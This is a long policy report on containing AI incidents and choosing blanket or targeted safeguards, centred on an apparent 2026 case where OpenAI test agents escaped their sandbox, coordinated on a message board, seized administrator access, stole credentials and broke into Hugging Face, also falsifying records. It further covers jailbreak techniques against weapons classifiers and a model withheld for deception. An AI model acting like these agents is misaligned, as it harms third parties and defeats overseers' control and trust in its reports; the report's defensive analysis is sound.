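The method works less well for deliberate misuse because attackers do not disclose how often they try, and failed attempts often go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, but Abraham and colleagues assigned deepfakes a phase, using GitHub stars to measure exposure. The two studies define the harm differently, so they do not directly contradict each other. Still, regulators should be cautious about basing policy on a deepfake trend that depends on such an indirect measure.

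Neither method is enough on its own to choose a safeguard. A receding harm can still be enormous, and Mengesha and colleagues note that a concentrating harm on a large scale may be more urgent than an escalating one on a small scale. Comparing two whole years can also hide a spike between them. Abraham and colleagues call their work exploratory and acknowledge that nobody has validated the number of phases beyond their two cases.

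### Signs that reporting is failing

Long delays are the easiest sign to measure, but a single figure doesn't show their cause. An operator should record the dates of each incident, its discovery and its report. A long gap before discovery points to weak detection, while a long gap between discovery and report points to slow approval or fear of the consequences. Averages can also mislead. For self-driving cars, the average delay was 170 days, but the fitted curve implies that half of incidents appeared within about 17 days. It is better to publish the median and the delay for the slowest tenth. A search of old logs will temporarily lengthen the recorded delays, so reports from such searches should be counted separately.

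A lack of near-miss reports is more worrying than a large number of them. If a company runs thousands of agents and reports five break-ins but no near-misses, it is far more likely that staff are not reporting harmless failures than that every failure of its controls led to a break-in. Managers can check by sampling blocked actions and exposed passwords and counting how many were reported. They should not set staff a target for reducing near-misses, because the easiest way to meet it is to stop reporting them.

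The third sign is that outsiders are the first to report most cases, which means victims and journalists know more about a company's failures than its own staff do. Reports from independent testers the company invited should be counted separately, since finding problems is their job. A low share of outside reports is reassuring only if outsiders have somewhere to send them. A company or regulator can check this by submitting a realistic test report through the company's public address and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can act on it.

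## Contain an incident and trace what is linked to it

Once a report reaches someone who can act on it, the team has to stop the activity, find out what else it affected and keep it from restarting. The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, covers this work in its "respond", "recover" and "report" stages. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing sandboxes, the isolated environments in which companies test AI models.

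### The steps in order

A team can work through seven steps. The word in brackets is the matching stage of the guidance.

1. Stop the activity (respond). Suspend the account, credential or test run at once, and leave permanent measures until later.
2. Preserve the evidence (respond). Copy logs and storage before anyone rebuilds a machine, and keep the copies where the agent or attacker cannot change them.
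3. Establish how far the incident reaches (respond). List what the agent or attacker read, changed and created, starting from the earliest sign instead of the first alert.
4. Trace what is linked to it (respond). Look for other accounts, credentials, runs and agents that could continue the same activity.
5. Tell those affected (report). Give them details that they can search for in their own records, such as account names, addresses and times.
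6. Fix the cause (recover). Closing the route that the agent used is not enough if it can find another.
7. Verify before resuming (recover). Have someone try to repeat the incident, including by other routes.

The steps overlap. Tracing usually turns up more activity to stop, and a team should warn likely victims as soon as it has something useful to tell them.

The agencies list collecting evidence before shutting activity down, but a team facing a live attack can rarely wait to stop it. Pausing a machine halts the activity and preserves the machine's contents for later study, while deleting it destroys the evidence.

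Stopping quickly depends on preparation. The guidance recommends agreeing in advance how to respond to particular scenarios and building tools that can terminate agents quickly. Saul (2026), who manages the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers respond to incidents, recommends a decision tree showing what staff can isolate without breaking the service and what harm doing nothing would cause.

Staff also need a rule for uncertain alerts. OpenAI adopted one after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule for test runs, where a needless pause wastes only some time and computing. It would be harsher on customers, because most alerts about rare events are false and a suspension could halt someone's business.

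Evidence can be unreliable when agents have had access to it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records it examined from the OpenAI incident. All the cases it found were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Investigators should therefore compare an agent's record with logs from other systems.

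Blanket safeguards can also hinder investigators. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack logs because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own computers. Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI turned off its cybersecurity classifiers for them. A company can avoid this delay by arranging an exemption, or preparing a model it can run itself, before an incident.

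### What to trace

Smallpox teams listed the people a patient had met. The links to trace in an AI incident are accounts, credentials, copies of a model and the channels that agents use to communicate.

A banned offender may have other accounts. Payment details, devices, network addresses and habits can connect them, but some of these links are weak. Suppose an offender has five other accounts and connects through a network address that 5,000 accounts share. Only 0.1% of the accounts at that address belong to the offender. If all five also use a program that only 1 in 500 of the others use, searching for both traits would return the five and about ten innocent accounts. Investigators can examine those 15 or so accounts individually, but if they banned them all, about two thirds of the bans would be wrong.

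When someone steals a password or key, investigators need to check everything it opens and any accounts or keys the thief created with it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes most of the agents' progress inside Hugging Face to exposed service credentials, which programs use to log in to other programs. Staff can easily overlook these credentials, so Saul advises organisations to list them before an incident.

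An attacker can get back in with any stolen credential that responders miss. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a simple search of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually recovered, because the agents had disguised their traffic. Replacing only those would have left the other three quarters usable. Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew about, then began replacing others as a precaution. The precautionary replacement is a small blanket measure within a targeted response, and it makes sense when replacing a credential takes less work than proving that nobody took it.

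If an agent misbehaved on its own, investigators also need to search other runs of the same model, starting with those that had the same task or tools, because every copy may have the same defect. Related models may have it too. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one internal research model powered about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack and that GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to the public.

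When agents can leave messages for each other, investigators have to identify which agents read the messages as well as which wrote them. On 10 July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials and posted them to a shared message board, where other agents could get them. It also matters where the credentials came from. The agent had found them in a public dataset, so outsiders could have found them there too.

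### Choose how to contain it

The usual containment measures differ in how fast they work, whom they affect and how easily a company can undo them. The times below are rough estimates for a company that has prepared.

| Means | Speed | Reach | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban an account | Minutes | One account, though its owner may open another | Easy, but an innocent user loses access in the meantime |
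| Revoke a credential | Minutes | Everyone who uses it, including its rightful owner | The owner needs a new one |
| Block a technique | Hours to weeks | Every user of the model | Easy, by loosening the block |
| Withdraw a feature | Minutes, if there is a switch | Every user of the feature | Easy, but ordinary users lose it in the meantime |
| Roll back a model | Minutes to hours, if an earlier version is ready | Every user, but with no benefit if the earlier version has the same defect | Easy |
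| Withdraw a model | Minutes to days, depending on how many places it runs | Every copy the developer controls, but none that others have downloaded | Easy technically, but customers may have to replace it meanwhile |

A team can begin with the narrowest measure that reliably stops the harm and widen it if the trace is incomplete. For example, if investigators know a thief has some of a service's keys but not which ones, they can suspend the whole service and restore access one key at a time.

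These measures do not undo what has already happened. Revoking a stolen key does not delete an administrator account that the thief created with it, and withdrawing a model does not remove what its agents left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access.

### Block a technique after a few examples

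Blocking a technique protects every user, but attackers can vary it. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested how well a block would cope with such variations. No known safeguard stopped every jailbreak (a request written to get round a model's safeguards), so they measured how well a defence adapts once someone has spotted an attack.

A language model generated many variations on each example, and five defences used these variations. The best defence screened incoming requests with a classifier trained on them. Given one example of each type of attack, it cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks that differed more from the examples by a factor of more than 15.

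Suppose an attack works 48% of the time. Cutting that rate by a factor of 240 leaves 0.2%, and cutting it by a factor of 15 leaves 3.2%. At 3.2%, someone who makes 20 independent attempts still has about a 48% chance of succeeding at least once. The block is much more useful if the company also stops accounts that keep trying.

Companies have since used this approach. When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described generating artificial jailbreaks similar to those it had discovered and training new classifiers on them. The classifier it added to Fable 5 after the US restrictions served the same purpose. But a company still has to notice the first example, and the 2024 study did not measure how long that takes.

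### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities, and relied on a sandbox to isolate the agents. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for each other on a shared internal service |
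| 26 May | Agents use the service to reach the internet; around this time, an internal team sees message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents are using a message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the service, and rebuild it |
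| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and discover its link to the break-in |

The responders on 5 and 6 July dealt well with the problem they could see. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the route the agents had used and told the software's developer about the flaw. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response were unaware of the message board and of the significance of the agents' communication. Other staff had seen the communication in May and June.

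OpenAI's response therefore failed to establish how far the incident reached and to trace what was linked to it. OpenAI closed one route, then restarted the tests while agents could still look for another and share what they found. Rebuilding the service also did not change the model. Some of the agents that started the new board ran on a model that had been in training while the earlier board and internet access were available.

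OpenAI's timeline shows how a narrow check can mislead. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but about 35 hours later agents got through. Even if those attempts had been a random sample of everything agents might try, three failures would be compatible with a success rate as high as 63%.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The agents spent the first two days mostly preparing from a computer outside both companies. On 11 July they took 7,677 actions, 44% of the total. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a similar test. Hugging Face found no changes to its public models and packages.

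Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July. It also asked Modal, a cloud company, to lock the agents out of a customer's computer that they were using as a base. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, and its agents went on to break into more of OpenAI's own systems.

On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between OpenAI's alert and the first steps to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from an internal store. Over the next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported that all workloads of the research model's family were shut down by 23 July, but it found and stopped another version on 29 July.

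OpenAI discovered the connection only by contacting the victim. On 20 July it warned Hugging Face about credentials it had found in its agents' files. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had spoken on 17 July, but only because OpenAI was a customer and wanted to know whether its data was affected. If they had exchanged technical details then, they might have discovered the connection three days earlier.

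Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the US guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance recommends that developers coordinate with affected parties and set up channels for outside reports, but it is voluntary, so victims cannot rely on developers to follow it. A checklist from the security training organisation SANS therefore includes whether potential victims' own plans cover a break-in caused by a supplier's test, including whom to call and what to request.

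### What METR's investigation adds

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Fifty-three agents had posted within three hours of the first message.

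One agent's discovery became a group effort through the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task, but they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help one another.

Wijk and colleagues also disagree with OpenAI and Hugging Face about the agents' main motive. The companies describe an attempt to steal solutions, but the investigators found that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test would be scored, because they wrongly expected a check on how they had obtained their answers. If so, moving the solutions somewhere safer would not have removed the agents' main reason to break in.

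At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, before Hugging Face intervened, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but do not know why. The attack continued without the coordinators, and more than a quarter of the actions that Hugging Face recorded took place on 12 and 13 July.

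OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes. The claim that leaders did not know about the message board therefore rests on OpenAI's account alone.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI for the data and could not run the main research model themselves. Many of the roughly 1,300 agent records were millions of words or word fragments long. The investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and caught it making mistakes. They tried to check its work but could not rule out that it had deceived them. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the account of motives, which required much more interpretation.

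### Would tracing or a uniform restriction have prevented it?

Faster tracing had a real chance of preventing the break-in, because the warning signs appeared weeks before it. An internal team saw forbidden internet access around 26 May, over six weeks before the break-in, and responders found the message board on 27 June, two weeks before it. On 5 July, the responders could have read the messages in the storage they preserved and seen that agents on separate tests were sharing ways to get round the controls, which would have been a strong reason to keep the tests off.

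But stopping every agent on the old board would not have prevented the break-in, because the tests that began on 7 July launched tens of thousands of new agents, which found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. Tracing could have prevented it only if it had led OpenAI to delay the restart or restrict the new agents too.

Once the new board existed, people could not have traced its users one by one quickly enough. An automatic alert might still have worked if it had led someone to halt all the tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though that estimate is somewhat generous because OpenAI already knew what to look for. The alert on 27 June did reach people in time, but they let the run continue. Under the new 30-minute rule, they would probably have had to pause it, because they had confirmed the activity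 was real.

The blanket alternative was to cut off every cybersecurity test from the internet and from any service shared with other runs. After discovering the incident, OpenAI initially blocked all outbound network access from its research sandboxes. Such a restriction works even if nobody understands what the agents are doing, and it would have covered the new agents of 7 July from the start.

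The sandbox was already supposed to isolate the agents, and they got out, so a stricter restriction that depended on the same shared service could have failed in the same way. Stricter restrictions also hinder research that needs software packages or web pages. OpenAI could have reduced this problem by restricting only cybersecurity tests and loading the files those tests needed beforehand.

Two milder restrictions would have helped, but probably would not have been enough. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its public products could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. A hundredfold reduction would still have left 12 of the 1,200 agents on the board, and a single agent started it. These instructions might also have made the test a worse measure of the model's full abilities.

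The other option was to remove tasks that seemed impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Each was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other tasks. Removing them would have relieved much of the pressure to cheat, but it would also have removed any hard tasks that a better model might solve.

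Cutting off all cybersecurity tests would have been the more reliable choice on 7 July if OpenAI had used several independent barriers and tested them. It would have burdened a small group of researchers and no customers. OpenAI would mainly have learned from better tracing that it needed to cut off the tests.

### Check that containment is complete

A team should be able to answer yes to each of these questions before it resumes normal activity:

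- Can the team account for every run, account and version of the model on its list? An independent inventory, such as billing records for computing, should show no others. A check like this might have found OpenAI's remaining version before 29 July.
- Do all the old credentials fail when someone tries them, and has the team deleted every account and key created during the incident?
- Are the agents' channels closed? A harmless test program in the same environment should be unable to read old messages or leave one for another program.
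- Can the team prove that its files are unchanged? Finding no sign of tampering is weaker evidence. Hugging Face compared its published packages with digital fingerprints of the expected versions, and they matched.
- Have people outside the response team tried to repeat the incident by several routes and failed, and did the monitors detect their attempts?
- Has the latest round of tracing found nothing new, and have affected organisations confirmed that the activity has stopped on their side?
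- After a limited restart, has the quiet period lasted at least three times the usual gap between cases? If cases used to occur at random about every two days, six quiet days would happen by luck only about 5% of the time. Days when the tests were off do not count.

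## Decide when a safeguard must apply to everyone

Containment starts after something has gone wrong, so it suits harms that people can tolerate discovering late and occasionally missing. For other harms, an operator has to restrict everyone in advance, including the great majority who would never have caused trouble, and it should be able to explain why.

### Conditions that call for a blanket measure

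Each of these conditions is a reason to use a blanket safeguard, provided the safeguard works and its burden is smaller than the harm it prevents:

- **The harm is irreversible.** Containment then has to succeed every time. If ten people attempt a catastrophic attack and investigators stop each one with 90% reliability, there is still about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Adding a blanket safeguard that independently stops 90% of attempts lowers the chance to about 10%.
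- **Nobody can recognise cases in time.** A student and a poisoner may ask the same question about a toxin, and the company may see nothing else until someone is hurt.
- **Spread outruns the response.** If R stays above 1 however hard investigators work, finding more cases only slows the growth.
- **Every copy has the defect.** Stopping the copies that have failed leaves all the others as they were.
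- **The risk is diffuse.** When most harm comes from people or uses that looked ordinary beforehand, there is no small group to target.
- **The safeguard costs almost nothing.** An operator need not prove that targeting would fail before it deletes passwords that no agent uses.

The conditions are not equally important. Irreversible harm can justify a heavy burden, but a defect in every copy of a model may not justify any if it only makes the model miscount words. "Everyone" can also mean a small group. If only cybersecurity tests are dangerous, the safeguard should cover all cybersecurity tests but not the company's other work.

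### What the weapons classifiers cost and achieve

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for one blanket safeguard, its filters for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced two classifiers, one to screen requests and one to screen answers as the model wrote them. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block. It then offered rewards for breaking the system, which led to one *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets past the safeguards on most of the dangerous questions in a field. According to Anthropic, the classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%.

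Later testing exposed two weaknesses. An attacker could scatter a harmful request across innocent-looking pieces of text for the model to reassemble, or get the model to answer in code words that a filter could not interpret without seeing the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) addressed both by having a single classifier read each answer together with the request.

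That took more computation, so they added a lighter first stage. This stage is a *probe*, a simple calculation on the model's internal signals as it writes, and it runs on all traffic with almost no extra computation. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then based its decision on a weighted combination of the two scores. Only about 1 in 110 of the exchanges that the probe passed on would have ended in a refusal. The probe's errors were also more independent than those of a second ordinary classifier, probably because the probe uses different evidence.

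The researchers paid people to attack four versions. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Added computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
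| One classifier reading request and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in computation is large and clear, but the evidence on protection is weaker than it looks in the table. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have exposed about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and there is about a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. The combined results for the three newer designs are stronger evidence, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. Even that comparison is rough, because some of the tests used different questions and rewards.

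The new system refuses 0.05% of requests, and the size of that drop depends on the baseline. The rate is 87% lower than the 0.38% published in 2025 and about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design. Either way, the rate is low, at 500,000 refusals per billion requests, some of them correct.

Savings like these can change which strategy is better. In the earlier cost example, the blanket safeguard beat targeting if its burden was below about 0.6 cents per use. Suppose each refusal costs a user $2 and each request costs 1 cent to compute. Based on its published figures, the 2025 system would then impose a burden of about 1 cent per use, which is above that limit. Anthropic says the system's successor adds about 1% to computing costs, and its burden would be about 0.11 cents per use.

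No attacker in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but experts outside the programme found some for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and much effort. A classifier of this kind makes an attack harder but not impossible. It may also make a successful attack less useful, because the workarounds impair the model's performance. On a test of difficult science questions, two workarounds cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 32% and 49%.

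A blanket safeguard also makes attackers easier to target, as long as somebody looks at accounts with repeated blocks. The one serious vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to discover, and someone who spends that long sending requests that a classifier keeps blocking leaves an obvious trail.

### Broader safeguards cost more

A filter for weapons requests disrupts little legitimate use, partly because few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help with weapons. A filter for hacking requests disrupts more, since defenders and attackers ask for much the same help. Fable 5's original safeguards, which covered hacking too, triggered in up to 5% of sessions. By comparison, a filter that refused 0.05% of requests at random would affect only about 1% of sessions, even if each session contained 20 requests.

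Security workers quickly noticed the filters. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez, describes researchers' complaints that simple tasks such as analysing code set them off.

The best measure of this burden is a comparison of the same model with and without the safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, have identical weights. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's published results, Fable, the version with the safeguards, scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Cyber safeguards caused the loss, even though the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A user with such a task gets a worse answer and may not know why.

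The fallback can also introduce risk. According to paddo, in one set of Anthropic's tests, every attack that succeeded did so against the weaker model that answers when Fable's classifiers trigger. Operators would miss this if they measured only what a safeguard blocks, so they should test the whole system, including the fallback.

Anthropic has narrowed the safeguards in steps. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. If the barred topics include nearly all the dangerous requests, most of the earlier blocks had added little safety. Fable 5.1 still blocked the same risky cyber exchanges as Fable 5, but Anthropic began allowing users to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

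### One model, two levels of access

Companies can also reduce the burden by deciding which users the safeguard applies to. Anthropic has kept Fable and Mythos as two versions of one model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the less restricted version, through two verification programmes. Security teams can also get advanced cyber capabilities on some of the company's cheaper models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

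In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced stronger baseline safeguards for all users and a trial of wider access for defenders. In April, the company released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for approved users, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

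OpenAI became more cautious after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in September that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced cyber capabilities of OpenAI's next model, Astra. Applicants to Daybreak, OpenAI's current scheme for vetted users, provide extra identification and explain their professional use. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI acknowledges that this will not prevent all misuse and describes it as an addition to its other cyber safeguards.

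Suppose 100,000 people apply for exemptions from a powerful model's safeguards, one in 1,000 is malicious, and the checks reject 90% of the malicious ones. Ten attackers would then have the model with few safeguards. That may be acceptable for hacking, because the company knows who the approved users are, can watch them more closely than it watches the public, and can act against any who attack someone. Ten is far too many for help with a biological weapon, so exemptions in biology should go to fewer people and unlock only the tasks their research needs.

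Vetting also makes approved accounts more valuable to thieves, and an identity check doesn't stop someone from using a stolen key, so targeted detection matters most in the vetted tier of a tiered system. A company could tie each approved account to particular devices and a stated project, and investigate any departure from them.

### Holding a model back

The bluntest blanket measure is to withhold a model from everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

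The company went further with the model after that, delaying *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

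These measures burden every customer but don't obviously hurt shareholders. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the company gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators could answer the question if their access extends to training schedules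 and Anthropic lets them publish what they see.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October 2026, because of how it behaved. The company confirmed the decision in September. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authority and whether it reported its own actions accurately.

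No targeted response could have dealt with such a model after release. If it exceeds its authority in one task in 10,000 and customers give it 10 million tasks a day, it causes 1,000 incidents a day, each in a different place, and it may misreport what it did. Withholding the model before anyone depends on it is also much easier than withdrawing it later.

But withholding a model from the public does not make it safe inside the company. OpenAI had never released the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion. Jain said that development must be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it". A release decision covers only shipping, so limits on internal use, like Anthropic's, must cover what happens inside the company.

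Amodei wants governments to be able to impose such measures. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his proposal to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejects stopping AI development altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first. The advantage of a conditional block is that a developer can end it by doing the safety work, but someone must measure both capability and safety well, which is hard when models suspect they are being tested.

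### Resilience or prevention

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical of restrictions on models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, the ability to absorb and respond to harm, and that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from an attempt to steal passwords, but a spam filter or a bank may have it. Refusing the request would block honest marketers, while thieves could still get help by splitting the job into parts that look harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few actors concentrate power and create single points of failure.

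This argument is strong for fraud, spam and much of hacking, because society gets thousands of chances to learn from such attacks and the same defences work against attackers who do not use AI. The argument also explains why blanket safeguards against hacking have been much more burdensome than the weapons filters.

The best reply is that resilience depends on surviving the early cases. A bank that loses money to a new kind of fraud can change its procedures by the following week. If someone releases an engineered virus, the first case may start a pandemic that kills people before anyone can apply the lessons. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues warn of large-scale loss of life and an irreversible loss of human control over AI. They want developers to show that their systems are acceptably safe, and governments to prepare policies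 that take effect automatically when AI reaches particular capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chaired, calls the difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may impose measures that turn out to be unnecessary, while waiting for strong evidence may leave society exposed.

Advocates of resilience can answer that almost any restriction looks worthwhile if the imagined disaster is large enough. Suppose a pandemic would kill 10 million people. A safeguard that lowers its yearly chance by 1 in 100,000 saves an average of 100 lives a year. If it lowers the chance by only 1 in 10 million, it saves one. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within a factor of 100, yet the safeguard is certain to cause refusals, delays and loss of competition.

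That objection is strongest against burdensome measures. A weapons filter that refuses one request in 2,000 is probably worth having even towards the pessimistic end of that range, so there is little need to settle the probability first. A long halt to all AI development would need far better evidence. Supporters of the two positions also recommend many of the same measures. Incident reporting, faster patching and better disease surveillance help whether or not a model refuses anything, and they are the only protection left when someone gets round the filter.

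### Published weights

Everything so far assumes that the developer runs the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor or recall the copies. It also cannot impose a classifier, because a classifier is a separate program that the user can leave out. Training the model to refuse helps only until someone retrains it.

A developer therefore has to decide before release, and it should assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. It should judge the model by what it can do after a determined person has retrained it to comply with harmful requests. If the retrained model would give serious help with a biological weapon, the developer can keep the weights private, or leave the dangerous material out of the training data and test again. Leaving the material out is harder to reverse than a learned refusal, though a user may still be able to supply it from elsewhere.

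Published weights also limit what safeguards on other companies' models can achieve, because people stopped by a safeguard may switch to an open model. Suppose a safeguard stops 90% of misuse on a closed model. If 60% of the people it stops move to an open model and succeed half as often there, the safeguard prevents 63% of the harm instead of 90%. If all of them move and succeed just as often, it prevents none. The closed model's company also can't monitor what people do after they switch.

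Displacement is thus a good argument against blocking what open models already do well, but a poor one for releasing a capability that no open model has. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says US frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and many leading Chinese models are free to download. A safeguard on a closed model may therefore delay access to a dangerous capability by only about a year. The delay is much more valuable if people use it to patch software or get DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

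### Four decisions

The table applies the six conditions to four kinds of incident.

| Condition | Criminal hacking campaign | Help with biological weapons | Emotional harm from chatbots | Agents exceeding their authority in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm | Partly | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Too late to recognise | Sometimes | Probably | Often | Often |
| Spread outruns response | For shared techniques and worms | Yes, once someone releases a pathogen | No | Yes, on shared channels |
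| Present in every copy | The capability is | The capability is | Yes | Probably |
| Diffuse risk | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cheap safeguard | Not for hacking in general | Yes, if narrow | Yes | Yes |

**A criminal hacking campaign calls for a targeted response.** A small number of operators cause much of the harm, they reuse tools and habits, and investigators can disrupt them repeatedly. Having models refuse all security work would burden defenders, and many attackers could switch to open models. Two blanket measures are still justified. An AI company should restrict capabilities that are well ahead of what criminals can get elsewhere, with exemptions for vetted defenders, and it should block a newly discovered jailbreak for every user at once. Some data theft takes only hours, so all potential victims should also take easy precautions, such as limiting what each access key can open.

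**Safeguards against help with biological weapons should apply to everyone.** A single missed case could cause unacceptable harm, and the decisive step may take place in a laboratory that no AI company can observe. The 2026 classifiers show that a narrow filter can run with little overhead. The filter should cover every public route to a capable model, and companies should check daily for gaps. Researchers need a vetted exemption for specific work. Investigators should still follow up on accounts that keep triggering the filter, because people beat it by trying repeatedly.

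The main objection to this verdict is that writing instructions is only part of making a weapon, and that obtaining materials and working safely with them may be harder. If so, the filter prevents less harm than it seems to. But its burden is so small that the filter would still be worthwhile unless it prevented almost no harm.

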